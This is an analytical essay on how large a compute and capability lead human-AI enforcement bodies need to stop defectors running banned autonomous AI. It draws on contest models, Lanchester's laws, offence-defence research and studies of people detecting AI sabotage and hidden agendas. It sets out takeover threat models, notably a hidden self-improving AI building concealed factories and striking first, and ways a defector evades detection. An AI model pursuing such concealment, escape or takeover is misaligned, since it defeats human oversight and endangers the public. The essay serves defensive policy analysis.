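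These experiments mostly used older AI that classified or predicted things. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which hinted at an improvement, but that improvement has not held up. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, teams again beat people alone (0.53) but fell short of the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The estimate of the shortfall comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused this. The analysis also lags behind the newest models because it includes only peer-reviewed work.

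Two 2026 studies looked more closely at work that resembles enforcement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 online workers and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions. The table gives the share of correct answers on five of the tasks, using the workers' majority vote as the human answer.

| Task | People | AI alone |
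|---|---|---|
| Finding facts by searching | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Answering questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Spotting an AI's hidden agenda in a conversation | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Detecting lies | 73.3% | 81.7% |

Across all the study's tasks, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. Passing questions to people when the AI was unsure raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, which was not a statistically significant gain. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could not be used to decide which questions to pass to people.

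Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement, partly because they had excluded tasks that AI already did well. Committees of three people scored 62.5 per cent and Anthropic's Sonnet scored 65.3. Only the committee was right on 12.7 per cent of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 per cent, so the required p/q was only about 1.2. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have scored 78.0 per cent. The researchers tested several automatic rules for choosing between the answers, using 260 combinations of data and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source.

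Even perfect choosing would raise accuracy only from 65.3 to 78.0 per cent. That is 1.19 times as many correct decisions, so a speed part above 1.19 would outweigh the gain, and in the running example it is 11. The human contribution looks better if mistakes do far more harm than delays, because the error rate would fall from 34.7 to 22.0 per cent.

People were also less useful as a check on the AI when it helped them. When Shi and colleagues showed people Sonnet's three likeliest answers, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. On unsafe plans drawn up by AI agents, people judged 89.7 per cent correctly unaided and 81.2 per cent with this help. The study was not designed to prove that the help caused the lower accuracy, but Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which giving people a choice of two AI answers helped significantly only where the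 AI was right. Working more closely with AI could therefore weaken the independent judgement that makes a person worth including in an enforcement team. To keep people's judgement separate from the AI's, Shi and colleagues propose showing them the evidence without the AI's verdict, or asking for their judgement first.

### Where agents still need people

AI has an advantage on questions with known answers, because nobody has to decide what to ask or when to give up. Most of the evidence that people still contribute comes from longer tasks.

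OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own researchers, who hand much of their work to coding agents. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities, judge the results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an unclear outcome. OpenAI doesn't compare these tasks with similar ones where nobody intervened, so some interventions may have been unnecessary. Success rates generally rose between January and July, which suggests that agents need less help than before.

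Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, with no human helper, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of credit for using the model. The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

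The two agents failed because of poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. A defector that relied on such agents for open-ended work would have the same weakness, however much compute it owned.

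Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, spending months on work for which the agents had six days. In a run on one of the questions, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, so the failures are less likely to be specific to one system. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, and better results would quickly weaken the case that human-AI teams still beat AI alone.

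### The handicap in enforcement work

None of these studies tested trained investigators, so applying them to enforcement takes some guesswork. H is most clearly above 1 in searching. The AI found facts more accurately than people did, and the financial supervisor's software can read trading records far faster than any investigator. A person who checked each search would add delay and probably errors. A person may help more in choosing where to search, because a long investigation can go wrong as the research agents did, by settling early on a poor lead. An investigator who looks in once a day and redirects the search spends little time and may save weeks.

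Human-AI teams and AI alone are closer in performance when the task is judging evidence. People and AI make different mistakes, and online workers matched GPT-5-mini at spotting a hidden agenda in a conversation. Xu and colleagues found that people were better at noticing manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage buried in routine operations. Experienced fraud investigators might do much better than online workers. But nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell which cases to give to people, and H is probably above 1 for a large stream of similar cases once delay is included. H may be slightly below 1 for a few important cases, if there are days to decide and the reviewer has not seen the AI's verdict.

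H is probably below 1 today for attribution, which means working out who is behind an offence. Investigators have to think of rival explanations, notice which ones they have not tested, and admit when the evidence is too weak to name anyone. The research agents were bad at this. One tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". The same mistake in an investigation could clear a guilty firm. The advantage of human-AI teams depends on weaknesses that newer models may not have, so enforcers should not expect to keep it for long.

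Deciding whether to use force, such as seizing a data centre or cutting off its power, requires forecasting the consequences and judging whether the harm is acceptable. AI may already be better at the forecasting, but no test can determine whether the harm is acceptable, and a society that bans autonomous AI will want a person to decide that anyway. An hour of deliberation makes little difference if the target will still be there tomorrow, so H is near 1, or below 1 if the person prevents a disastrous mistake. But if the target is software that can copy itself elsewhere within minutes, H is far above 1 even if the person always decides correctly.

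## How large a lead the offence-defence balance demands

To win, the enforcers need a capability margin, R/H, of at least M. Economists and military analysts have formulas that calculate the chance of winning from the size of a lead. The enforcers can use these to find M once they decide how often they are willing to lose.

### From effort to a chance of winning

A *contest success function* takes the effort that each side puts into a contest and gives each side's probability of winning. Economists apply such functions to wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and lobbying. The most common one depends only on the ratio of the two efforts. If E is the enforcers' effective force after the human handicap and D is the defectors', the enforcers win with probability

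P = E^m / (E^m + kD^m)

The exponent m sets how decisive a lead is. At m = 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is one ticket, so a side with ten times its opponent's effort wins ten times out of eleven. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends this form for contests such as radio jamming, where spending more on countermeasures helps but never guarantees success. At m = 2, the same lead wins 100 times out of 101. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, treat the exponent as a measure of noise. The outcome approaches pure chance as m approaches zero, and the stronger side becomes certain to win as m grows without limit.

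The constant k is the defectors' advantage. When the two sides have equal force, the defectors win k times for every win by the enforcers. Jia and Skaperdas use constants like this for contests in which one side holds a better position, as a defender usually does. A good hiding place would raise k, but slow or mistaken human decisions would not, because they are already included in H.

To find the lead that gives a chosen P, divide P by 1 − P, which leaves E^m/(kD^m). Multiplying by k and taking the m-th root gives

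M = E/D = (kP / (1 − P))^(1/m)

The table shows M for some illustrative values.

| Chance of winning | k = 1, m = 1 | k = 1, m = 2 | k = 10, m = 1 | k = 10, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 90 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | 990 | 31 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 32 | 9,990 | 100 |

The running example uses a margin of M = 10, which gives the enforcers a 99 per cent chance when k is 1 and m is 2. The threefold advantage assumed so far for the financial supervisor gives only 90 per cent, and its actual margin over the trading firm, 1.8, gives about 77 per cent. With an elevenfold handicap, the supervisor would need 110 times the firm's effective compute to reach a margin of 10.

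The result depends heavily on m, and there is little evidence about its value even for ordinary wars. Jia and Skaperdas found only a few attempts to estimate such functions from battles. One of these, by Rotte and Schmidt, used records of battles since 1600. An increase of one in the force ratio, such as from two-to-one to three-to-one, added about 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success. Better leadership added about 45 points and better intelligence about the enemy 26. Historians rated the leadership and intelligence knowing who had won, which may exaggerate both effects. But if resources matter this little compared with other factors, a value of 2 for m may be generous to the enforcers. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding", because the weaker side does better in them than its share of the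 resources would suggest. At m = 0.5, the enforcers would need a lead of about 9,800 for the same 99 per cent.

The ratio formula may also be the wrong one for opponents who hide. Under it, doubling both sides' efforts changes nothing. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought it suited open battlefields where both sides have full information. Where there are refuges and information is poor, he preferred a formula based on the difference between the two efforts:

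P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(E − D)))

With c = 0.04, a value from his examples, the enforcers need a lead of 115 units for a 99 per cent chance of winning, whatever the defector's size. Against a defector with 100 units, they need 215, or about twice as many. Against a defector with 10 units, they need 125, which is more than twelve times as many and still more than half of what they need against the larger defector.

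### When every attempt must fail

A 99 per cent chance of stopping one defector gives poor protection against many. If 100 defectors make independent attempts, the enforcers stop all of them only 37 per cent of the time. To stop all 100 with 99 per cent confidence, they must win each contest with a probability of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99 per cent, which is odds of about 9,950 to 1. With k = 1, the required lead M rises from 99 to about 9,950 at m = 1, and from 10 to about 100 at m = 2.

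The total force needed also depends on timing. If the attempts come one after another, the enforcers can reuse the same force each time. If all 100 come at once, they have to divide it, and at m = 2 they need 10,000 times the force of a single defector.

This calculation pessimistically assumes that the defectors are independent. If they all ran the same software and hid the same way, one detection method might catch all of them, and M could stay close to 10. The enforcers also do not always have to stop every attempt. If the trading firm evades the supervisor for a year, the supervisor can still fine it afterwards. The higher figures apply where one success would be irreversible, such as an AI system copying itself beyond anyone's reach.

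### Why the total amount of effort matters

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that when attacker and defender both invest more, the increase favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simplest example is an invasion. Suppose the front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker packs its own into as few points as possible. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where the defender has only 0.1. Overcoming that uses up 0.2 units of the attacker's force, and the other 0.8 gets through. When each side has two units, 1.2 get through, but when each has four, only 0.8 do. At five units each, the defender has half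 a unit at every point. Overcoming that would use up a full unit, which is the most the attacker can fit at a point, so nothing gets through, however large its army.

Garfinkel and Dafoe see something similar in the German invasion of France in 1940. France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the German plan exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

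The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

A × (N − D)/N

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. Better tools for finding flaws could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits sooner. The model leaves out new flaws, so in practice defenders have to repair flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

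Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. The defender must be able to hold any point it covers fully, and with enough investment it must be able to cover every point. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed if and only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile defence probably does not achieve full coverage. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its missile, an average of one missile gets through when ten face ten interceptors, and ten get through when 100 face 100. More interceptors per missile would help, but a defender cannot build a solid wall of them because they would interfere with one another. Drones that hover and coordinate might come closer to full coverage, though Garfinkel and Dafoe regard this as far from certain.

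Where full coverage is possible, the enforcers need a fixed amount of force, not a multiple of the defector's. Suppose a defector can hide its system in any one of 1,000 data centres. If inspections are reliable, enforcers who can inspect 500 of them will find it half the time, however much compute they have for other purposes. If they can inspect all 1,000, they will find it even if the defector has far more compute. The defector's best response would be to build a data centre that the enforcers don't know about.

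### Numbers against quality

Military analysts use a different method, Lanchester's laws, to work out how many weak units it takes to beat strong ones. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed these laws of combat during the First World War, and each assumes a different kind of fighting.

Suppose *E* enforcer units fight *D* defector units, and every unit can aim at any enemy unit. If each defector unit destroys enforcer units at a rate of *a* per hour, and each enforcer unit destroys defector units at a rate of *b* per hour, the enforcers lose *aD* units per hour and the defectors lose *bE*. Under this model, known as the *square law*, *bE*² − *aD*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the enforcers outlast the defectors if *bE*² is greater than *aD*². If the defectors' units are 11 times as effective, the enforcers need only slightly more than √11, or about 3.3, times as many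 units to win. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) states that an army facing twice its own numbers must be more than four times as effective to win.

The *linear law* describes one-on-one duels and fire into an area without a specific target. Each side's losses then depend on the numbers on both sides, and bE − aD stays constant. Enforcers whose units are 11 times weaker need 11 times as many units. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient combat with hand weapons and to modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains that a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor soldiers only under the square law.

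Dividing R by H follows the linear law, under which an elevenfold human handicap cancels an elevenfold lead. Under the square law, the same handicap would cancel only a 3.3-fold lead, and the supervisor would need about 33 times the firm's compute instead of 110. But the square law applies only when many units can act against the same target at once. Enforcers cannot concentrate on a defector they have not found, so the linear law is the safer assumption until they find it. After that, the square law becomes more plausible if the target cannot move.

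Both laws describe real battles poorly. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted data from the whole of that Second World War campaign. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), a study of the Battle of Kursk, reports no consensus on any law for total losses. The Dupuy Institute's *lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on historical data, none of which could establish the square law or, really, the linear one. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compares the square law with the newer model it proposes. At Kursk, the square law predicted losses less accurately than guessing the average would have. At Iwo Jima, it matched the newer model in one of three scenarios.

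Lanchester's laws also leave out luck. Hirshleifer points out that they correspond to the ratio formula when m is infinite, so the side with the larger adjusted force always wins. The figures of 3.3 and 11 are therefore break-even points, and enforcers who wanted a 99 per cent chance of winning a contest where luck matters would need more.

### Who is on the offensive

An enforcer must defend its own computers, its staff and the public from defectors, and also attack by finding the defectors' systems and shutting them down. The defectors mostly need to stay hidden. The advantage k can therefore be quite different for each part of the contest.

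A common rule of thumb in ground warfare, which Garfinkel and Dafoe mention, is that an attacker needs three times the defender's force at the point where it tries to break through. If that ratio gives an even chance, then at m = 2 the defender's advantage k is 9, and an attacker who wants a 99 per cent chance needs about 30 times the defender's force. Enforcers who raid a well-protected site might need similar force ratios.

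Searching may be easier because it can continue for years. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The arguments for attackers include that they need only one success and can choose when to strike. Both points help enforcers who are searching for a hidden system, because the defector has to avoid detection every time. If each month of searching has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the system, the enforcers find it within a year 46 per cent of the time and within five years 95 per cent of the time. A long search helps only if the defector can do little harm before the system is found and is not gaining strength quickly.

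Better defences do not necessarily make the search easier. The blog The Course Correct argues that any two rivals have two balances, one for each direction of attack. In its example, one country's attack costs three times as much as the other's defence, while the reverse attack costs only a sixth as much as the defence against it. The product of the two ratios is 3 × 1/6, or 1/2, and because this is below 1, both countries have a reason to attack first. A supervisor that secured its own network would be harder to sabotage but no closer to finding the trading firm's hidden software. A defector that expected the enforcers to find it eventually, and could not survive a raid, would have a reason to strike them first.

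If the defector is another state, the cost of deterring it matters as well as the chance of beating it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires heavy arming and any war is large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly.

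### Legal limits and defeat in a single domain

The contest formulas include how much force each side has but not what it may do with that force. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that AI systems built to defend people from hostile AI will have to obey the law, because their owners are liable for what they do. A hostile system can spread to any server it can hack, spend stolen money and manipulate people into helping it. Defenders have lawful funding, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, which attackers may lack. Barten and Martin do not estimate which side these differences favour.

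The limits depend on who runs the defence. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but may be able to do little outside them. Police have wider powers, but only on their own territory and only after someone has broken a law. An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but typically not against its own citizens. A security service can act in secret, but runs a similar risk if discovered. An AI that had taken over the functions of a state would have the widest powers, but if it decided everything itself, it could no longer be called a hybrid. Barten and Martin add that looser rules for defenders could threaten citizens.

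They worry in particular about an attacker that gains control without breaking any law. A ban on autonomous AI removes part of this problem, because running the system is already an offence and police can act before the system does anything else. But if the trading firm moves its software to a country with no such ban, the supervisor's compute may be useless.

Barten and Martin also propose a "single domain theorem" that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and victory there is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, so the important question is whether winning any single domain is enough for a takeover. They judge that biology currently favours attackers strongly and cyber conflict favours them moderately, but they call these estimates speculative and give no data for them.

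The theorem means that the enforcers cannot use a large lead in one domain to make up for a shortfall in another. If there are five such domains and the enforcers have an independent 99 per cent chance of winning each, they win all five only 95 per cent of the time. To win all five 99 per cent of the time, they need a 99.8 per cent chance in each, which raises M from 10 to about 22 in every domain.

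Enforcers need a much smaller lead if a defector has to get past every defence than if getting past any one is enough. Barten and Martin recommend several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer covers the gaps in another. Suppose a defector must buy chips without attracting attention, hide the data centre that runs them, and break into other people's computers. If the enforcers have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping it at each stage, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. With k = 1 and m = 2, each layer needs a lead of 3. Even with a separate force for each layer, the total is 9 times the defector's force, whereas a single layer with the same overall success rate would need 32 times. The layers have to be independent, since one corrupt official with access to all of them could undo the benefit.

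### Doubts about the concept

Some people doubt that AI will change the offence-defence balance much, because earlier technologies rarely did. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyber attacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The share of the world's people who die in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. The sceptics tentatively suggest that this is because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a new technology tends to help both sides attack and defend.

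War deaths are a weak measure of the offence-defence balance, because they also depend on politics and on how leaders respond to new weapons. Machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders an advantage in the First World War, and millions of people still died. Stability between states is also weak evidence about individuals, because one person acting alone can now kill many more people than in 1400. The sceptics' explanation fits the enforcers' case especially badly, because it requires both sides to adopt the new technology, and a society that bans autonomous AI has chosen not to.

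Other critics consider the balance too vague to measure. Lohn thinks it is probably not feasible, or even desirable, to define a single balance for cyber conflict, because the term can refer to expense, damage, the risk of coercion or inconvenience. He also cites earlier work in which estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations differed by a factor of a million. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) argue that critics exaggerate the difficulty. They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

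That definition works because it specifies an objective and a particular defender. It also avoids assuming that if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million must offset $2 million, an assumption Garfinkel and Dafoe criticise in some other definitions. An estimate of M also needs to specify the objective and the defender. If the supervisor only wants to freeze the trading firm's accounts, one order to a bank may be enough, and M could be well below 1. If it wants to delete every copy of the firm's software, including one on a server in a country that refuses to cooperate, even unlimited compute may not be enough.

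## How much more compute the enforcers need, and how long it lasts

With a required ratio of 10 and a human handicap of 11, the enforcers need 10 × 11 = 110 times the defectors' effective compute at the moment of confrontation. The confrontation may come months after the defection began, and if the defectors grow quickly in the meantime, the enforcers need a much larger lead at the start. These leads are illustrative, as are the values of M and H used to calculate them.

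### What more compute can and cannot do

An enforcement body with more compute can run more copies of its software, run each copy faster, or train a better model. Extra copies help with work that can be split up, such as searching the accounts of thousands of companies, and running faster helps until the software has to wait for a person. A better model can help with almost everything, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that returns usually diminish as developers spend more. The paper adds that a slight edge can still matter a lot when the aim is to beat an opponent, as in algorithmic trading, where a marginally faster trader can take the profit.

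More compute cannot shorten the time a person takes to decide. Suppose the supervisor's present machines need 1,000 hours to find a defector, and investigators then need 48 hours to check the evidence and order a seizure. Ten times the compute would at best cut the total from 1,048 hours to 148, and a hundred times would cut it to 58, but no amount would bring it below 48. R/H leaves out that limit, so it overstates what extra hardware can do. The 48-hour delay matters little if the defector's machines stay where they are, since even a defector that doubles every month grows by only about 5 per cent in that time. But if its software can move to another country in an hour, a lead of 110,000 is no more useful than a lead of 110, because the software can leave before investigators order the seizure.

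*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do, and finds the same kind of ceiling. At the paper's value for how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited compute raises output to about 5.9 times what the people could produce alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and to about 370 times if it can do nine-tenths. If no task can substitute for another, those ceilings fall to 2 and 10 times, the same as under Amdahl's law. The lower ceilings fit enforcement better, because nothing can substitute for a decision that the law reserves for a person.

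### The lead needed at the start

Suppose the defectors' effective compute doubles every d months and the enforcers' doubles every e months. To have a lead of M × H left after a response time of T months, the enforcers must start with

R = M × H × 2^(T/d − T/e)

The table assumes that the defectors double every month and the enforcers every year.

| Response time | Growth factor | Starting lead, H = 11 | Starting lead, H = 1 |
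|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 110 | 10 |
| 1 month | 1.9 | 208 | 19 |
| 3 months | 6.7 | 740 | 67 |
| 6 months | 45 | about 5,000 | 453 |
| 12 months | 2,048 | about 225,000 | about 20,500 |

On these assumptions, a tenfold increase in the starting lead gives the enforcers only about 3.6 more months. Removing the human handicap entirely would help as much as finding the defector 3.8 months sooner. The handicap and the search time overlap in practice, because slow human decisions can also lengthen the search.

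The lead the enforcers need depends far more on how fast the defectors grow than on how fast the enforcers grow. For a six-month response, the required lead is about 5,000 if the defectors double every month and the enforcers double every year. If the enforcers doubled every six months instead, it would fall only to about 3,500. If the enforcers still doubled every year but the defectors doubled every three months, it would fall to about 310.

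### Whether a defector could grow that fast

Doubling every month means growing about 4,000-fold in a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, doubling it about every six months. OpenAI did this openly, and it has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026.

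A defector would therefore have to get most of its growth from stolen machines or better software. The highest estimate of software progress discussed below is a 60-fold gain in a year, or a doubling about every two months, and that took a whole industry. Adding hardware growth at OpenAI's rate would shorten the doubling time only to about a month and a half, so monthly doubling is a pessimistic assumption for the enforcers.

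Money limits growth too. If the trading firm rents $1 million of computing in its first month, it has to rent $32 million in the sixth, and its profits may shrink once its trades move prices. Each doubling of hardware also adds purchases, electricity use and people who might talk, so fast growth tends to shorten the response time. The bottom rows of the table combine fast growth with a long response time, and the two rarely occur together.

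Growth through software alone would leave fewer traces. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems do AI research that makes their software better at doing more of it, so progress keeps accelerating on the same hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such an explosion is possible, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite hardware limits.

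Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate how likely such an explosion is. It needs two things to happen fast enough: AI must take over research tasks, and each unit of compute must yield more research on the tasks already automated. For each condition, the model calculates how many times the relevant quantity doubles when total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates only if both numbers are above 1. The estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations. In this model, growth speeds up above the threshold and slows down below it, so a steady monthly doubling, which simplifies the arithmetic, would almost never occur.

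A small defector would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out what they need for experiments and training new models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review by University of Chicago researchers, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only to the extent that a developer has the training compute to use them. A defector with a few hundred chips would reach both limits long before a large company did.

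### The argument that a hidden defector wins

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that a defector could win. He assumes that engineers have learned to make AI systems follow their owners' orders and that many owners have systems able to improve themselves. An owner could then tell a system to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, use them to increase its own intelligence, and develop new weapons until one is good enough. If the factories are too easy to find, the system can build them underground or far from Earth. Better network security does not help much, because the system avoids the defended networks. Whoever attacks first probably wins, so every owner has a reason to attack before the others. Herd expects the worst people to go first, since more ethical ones will hesitate to risk mass destruction.

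Herd's defector outlasts any starting lead only because it both grows quickly and can stay hidden indefinitely. But he gives no growth rate, and factories need materials and energy, which the enforcers' economy has in far larger amounts. If the defector only doubled every year, as the enforcers do in the table, it could hide for decades without gaining on them.

A commenter under the post objects that if a first strike can win, the side that wants to prevent one can launch it too. The leading group could use it to stop anyone else from building such systems, which people in this debate call a *pivotal act*. If the strike couldn't stop others from building them, an attacker couldn't keep its victory either. Herd accepts that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but he worries that the leaders will delay because a pivotal act could be bloody or start a nuclear war, and that someone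 worse will then act first. After the discussion, he came to think that the first groups with such systems would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread.

This exchange favours enforcers who already have a lead and are willing to use it early. It does little to help enforcers who must wait for a person to confirm each suspicion, because the hidden defector relies on that delay.

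### Who holds the compute

Most AI compute belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data do not capture every chip. Google alone holds around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies will rise from $770 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027.

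The companies that use the compute don't always own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI measures use in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its maximum speed relative to Nvidia's H100. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are median estimates with wide margins of error, and they add up to about 6.1 million.

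A society could easily own 5,000 times as much compute as a defector without its enforcers being able to use it, because most of it is already used to serve customers or do research. Suppose an enforcement body had 1 per cent of the five developers' total, or about 61,000 H100-equivalents, and software as good as the defector's. With H at 11, it could confront a defector that had up to about 560 H100-equivalents. If the defector doubled its compute every month and the response took one month, the enforcers would succeed only if the defector had started with fewer than 300. If the response took six months, that limit would fall to about 12. If the enforcers could requisition all 6.1 million, they could take six months to respond to a defector that started with about 1,200.

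The power to requisition computers quickly may therefore be more useful to the enforcers than a large permanent fleet. But it would also enable them to disrupt much of the economy, and getting human approval to use it would take time.

### What defectors can download

A defector can use AI that someone else trained. Developers of *open-weight models* publish the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

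Both figures come from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly. In cyber capabilities, which matter most for hiding and for breaking into other computers, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

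By a rough estimate, such a lag adds little to R. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used to train the largest models grows about 5-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold. If efficiency triples, effective training compute grows 15-fold in a year. A four-month lag then amounts to a factor of about 2.5, and a seven-month lag to a factor of about 5. Enforcers who need a factor of 110 must therefore get most of it by running their models on more hardware.

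Enforcers also can't count on keeping their best models to themselves. Pilz and colleagues warn that rival companies, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal the parameters of leading models, and a successful theft would eliminate the lag.

### How soon a fixed capability becomes cheap

The discussion so far compares the two sides with each other. Some dangers depend only on what the defector can do. Suppose that training an AI system able to design a devastating weapon takes 1,000 times the hardware a defector has today. As algorithms improve, the hardware needed for that same capability falls, and it comes within the defector's reach after

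years = log(1,000) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Estimates of the yearly gain range from 3 times to 60 times. The most widely cited figure, 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and covers 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates about 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, found 16 or 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averaged the results (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, 2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews such estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

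| Source | Yearly gain | Years until a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.7 |

Cheaper chips shorten these times further. The computing power that a dollar of AI hardware buys doubles about every two years, according to a figure Pilz and colleagues cite. For a defector with a fixed budget, that would cut the 6.3 years to about 4.8.

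The MIRI estimate comes closest to measuring what a defector needs, because it tracks the least compute anyone has used to match a given level of capability. It is also the least certain, with an expected gain of about 20-fold over the next year and an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic accepts that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but thinks this overstates catch-up progress as a whole. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work.

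Some of the models that took the least compute to train needed so little because their developers trained them on the output of larger models, a method called *distillation*. The usual estimates count only the compute used to train the small model. A defector who wanted to use distillation would first need access to a larger model, although an open-weight one might be enough.

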